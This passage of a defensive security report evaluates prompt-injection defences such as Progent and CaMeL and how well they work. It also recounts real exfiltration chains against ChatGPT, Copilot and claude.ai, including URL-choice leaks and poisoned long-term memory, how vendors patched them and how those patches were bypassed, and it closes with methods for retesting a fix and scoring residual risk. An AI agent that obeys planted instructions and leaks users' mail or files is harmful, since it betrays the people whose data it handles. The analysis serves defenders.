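Several research systems apply this idea to whole agents. Progent works out from the user's request which tools the agent may use, and blocks the rest. CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from and stops untrusted data from reaching a consequential action. In tests by Ma and colleagues, rewritten attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 52.4% with no defence. CaMeL protected agents best overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. With DRIFT, which adds a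 language model as a judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 45.6% of ordinary tasks, down from 70.2%.

Ma and colleagues found that Progent reduced usefulness by at most 7 percentage points. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found a much larger reduction with a weaker, open-weight model.

| Simulated software | Attack success without Progent | Tasks completed without Progent | Tasks completed with Progent |
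|---|---|---|---|
| Slack (chat) | 58% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace (office) | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |

Progent held the average attack success rate to between 2% and 4%, but it needed about 15 times as many calls to the model. In the simulated office, the attack never worked even without Progent, so Progent halved the agent's usefulness without preventing any attacks. A stronger attack might have changed that, but a developer should measure the danger before adopting a defense with such large drawbacks.

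A narrow limit can be far cheaper. Blocking outside guests costs the accountancy firm only one function, which it seldom uses.

Requiring approval keeps the function but relies on the employee. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) warns that frequent warnings train people to click without thinking. OpenAI therefore tries to ask for approval rarely, and when it does, it shows the user the information that would be sent.

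Withdrawing a feature is the most certain repair and usually the quickest. It is also the easiest to reverse, so it is a sensible first step while the vendor builds something better. The repair can be incomplete, though, because the vendor may offer the same function elsewhere or withdraw it in only some combinations.

### Repairs that closed one path

In the ShadowLeak attack, which the security company Radware discovered, ChatGPT's research agent added private data from a user's email to the end of a web address and opened it. According to Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025), a simple version of the attack worked about half the time, and more persuasive wording worked considerably more often. ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) dates Radware's report to 18 June 2025 and the patch to early August.

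To stop attacks of this kind, OpenAI allowed ChatGPT to open web addresses only exactly as it had received them. *ZombieAgent* explains how Radware got around this rule. The attacker's email supplied a set of finished addresses, and ChatGPT leaked the data through its choice of which ones to open, without altering any of them. OpenAI had blocked one method of writing data into a request, but ChatGPT still had the full lethal trifecta.

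ZombieAgent also bypassed a restriction on ChatGPT's long-term memory. The restriction blocked memory in any chat that had already used connected services such as Gmail, and was meant to stop an email from storing lasting instructions. But a chat could still use memory first and connected services afterwards, and a file the user shared could write to memory. One shared file could therefore make ChatGPT look for the attacker's instructions in every later conversation.

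Radware reported ZombieAgent on 26 September 2025, less than two months after the ShadowLeak patch. The bounty platform Bugcrowd reproduced it within four days, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, 81 days after the report. Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* says OpenAI responded by restricting which links from emails the agent could open.

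In January 2026 OpenAI described a broader rule. ChatGPT can automatically open an address only if an independent crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already seen that exact address on the public web. An address that existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. If the crawler hasn't seen the address, ChatGPT must try another site or show the user a warning. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* dates an early version of this check to around August 2025, so that version either had a gap or didn't yet cover everything Radware attacked. The blog considers the problem unsolved but says attacks have become more complex. OpenAI promises only to prevent quiet leaks through the address, and doesn't claim that the pages ChatGPT opens are trustworthy.

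Microsoft 365 Copilot has a similar history. EchoLeak started with an email and ended with an image that the employee's browser loaded through an approved Microsoft service. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), published on 15 June, describes a theft that started with a link and ended in much the same way. It needed three weaknesses:

- Copilot's search page treated text in the link as an instruction, so one click set Copilot searching the employee's mailbox.
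- Microsoft's output filter made images harmless only once the answer was complete, by which time the browser had already loaded them.
- The list of approved sites included Bing, which would fetch an attacker's address on request.

Nothing suggests that the EchoLeak repair failed. It closed a route from email, and SearchLeak used a different route. *Reprompt* (Taler, 2026) describes an earlier attack in which Varonis used the same link trick on the consumer version of Copilot. Varonis was surprised to find that the trick also worked on the business version. Microsoft had evidently repaired the consumer version without making the same repair to the business one. It rated SearchLeak critical, although under its late-2024 severity table a theft that needs a click would be only "important".

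*Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) reports a chain of three flaws that the company Oasis Security found in the chat site claude.ai, one of which Anthropic fixed before the others. A link could fill the chat box with a prompt containing instructions that the user couldn't see. Claude's closed-off computing environment could still contact Anthropic's file service, where an attacker with an account could collect stolen data. An address on claude.com would forward visitors to any site, so an attacker could buy a search advertisement that appeared to lead to Anthropic.

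When Oasis published its findings on 18 March, Anthropic had fixed the flaw that allowed hidden instructions and was still working on the other two. The page gave the same status after an update on 27 May, though the update may have been about something else. Fixing the hidden instructions first was reasonable, since it broke the attack chain immediately. But fixing the file service was more valuable, because anyone who found a new way to plant instructions could have used the service again.

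In EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the claude.ai case, the data left through an address the vendor owned. Lists of approved addresses tend to include the vendor's own services, which may forward, fetch or store things for strangers. Varonis advises security teams to check their lists for such services. Gaps keep appearing even in careful designs. Willison (2026) reports that Ayush Paul found a hole in Claude's tool for fetching web pages, whose design against data theft had impressed Willison.

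### Who receives the fix

A fix to a hosted product reaches every user at once, while a fix to an installed assistant protects only the people who update it. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its own servers, for example, so customers had nothing to install, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot SearchLeak Vulnerability That Could Expose Emails and Files*.

Fixes to a model spread less evenly. Many providers let a business customer choose a dated release and stay on it, a practice called version pinning, so that the customer's product doesn't suddenly behave differently. If the accountancy firm's supplier does this, a safer release doesn't help the firm until the supplier tests it and switches. In the meantime, the provider can help pinned customers by putting a filter in front of every release, and it can eventually make them switch by retiring the old one.

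A customer who has switched to a newer model may still sometimes get answers from an older one. When certain filters block a request to Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic can pass it to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8's 5.5% on the Gray Swan test was about twice the 2.8% of Fable 5, Fable 5.1's predecessor. Anthropic rightly included requests passed to Opus 4.8 when it measured Fable 5.1's resistance to prompt injection, and still found Fable 5.1 more robust on an outside benchmark than any earlier Anthropic model.

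Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so existing copies keep running unchanged after a safer release. A company that has fine-tuned its own copy would have to repeat that training on the new release. Musser and colleagues warned that mitigations may not carry over between fine-tuned versions of a model, so the company would also have to test the result. For such copies, limits in the surrounding software are often the only quick fix.

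### Checking the fix

Suppose the supplier changes the accountancy firm's assistant so that its software refuses to invite anyone from outside the firm. A tester should start by replaying the original email with the same settings and the same request from the employee. If the attack worked in 20 of 50 tries before the change and in none of 50 afterwards, its true success rate is now probably below about 6%. Without the earlier figure, the 50 failures might only mean that the tester had set up the attack badly.

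The tester should also check the block without the model, by sending the calendar software a request to invite an outsider. If the model ignores the email in all 50 tries, the block is never triggered, so those tries don't show whether it works. A few direct requests can test this quickly, and they should include less obvious cases, such as adding a guest to an existing event or inviting a mailing list that has outside members.

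The next step is to test reworded attacks. Ma and colleagues' method is a good model because it needs few resources and assumes no inside knowledge. But a rewritten attack isn't always stronger. In a few of their tests, mostly against weak defences, the rewritten attacks did worse than the fixed one. In the Progent study, the adapted attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard one. A tester should therefore run both and report the higher rate. The tests should include vague user requests, because filters failed most often on those.

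Testing other routes matters at least as much. For each repair, the tester can check what the attacker is still able to do. ZombieAgent came from reversing the order of two steps, and SearchLeak came from trying a known trick on a related product. For the assistant, the tester might put the same instruction in an attachment or a calendar invitation, and look for data leaving through an image, a draft or a shared file.

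The tester should record the same details as in the original report, plus which safeguards were on. It also helps to test with and without the repair, because this separates the effect of the safeguards from the effect of a better model. Anthropic did this when it tested its browser extension without safeguards, with the old ones and with the improved ones.

Finally, the tester should repeat a set of ordinary tasks to see what the repair has broken. The set should include harmless emails that look like instructions, such as a client asking the firm to forward an invoice, because a filter is most likely to block those by mistake.

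### Rating and recording what is left

Here is what the supplier's record might look like, with invented results.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Flaw | The model obeys instructions in incoming email |
| Repair | Software refuses all guests from outside the firm |
| Original attack | Client data left in 20 of 50 tries before, 0 of 50 after |
| Reworded attacks | The model tried to invite an outsider in 31 of 500 tries; the software refused all 31 |
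| Direct requests to the calendar | The software refused 40 of 40 |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 192 of 200 before, 190 of 200 after |
| Still open | A planted email can put a false account number in a summary |
| Test again after | A new model release, a new tool or a change to guest settings |

The 31 attempts show that the model still has the flaw and that only the software prevents the theft. If somebody later allows outside guests again, or gives the assistant a new way to share files, the danger returns.

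The supplier can now rate the residual risk by scoring the path that remains. With outside guests blocked, the calendar attack no longer costs the firm any confidentiality. The false account number is a high loss of integrity, and the employee has to act on it, so the analyst would record that the attack requires user interaction. With the other CVSS 3.1 answers as before, and ordinary importance for integrity, the score is

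8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 + 6.42 × 0.56 = 2.835 + 3.595 = 6.43, which rounds up to 6.5.

The firm's rating therefore falls from 9.3 to 6.5. If the supplier had closed the report after testing only the calendar, the firm would have recorded a rating of 0. At 6.5, somebody at the firm has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk or reduce it further, for instance by confirming every new account number by phone. The record should name that person.
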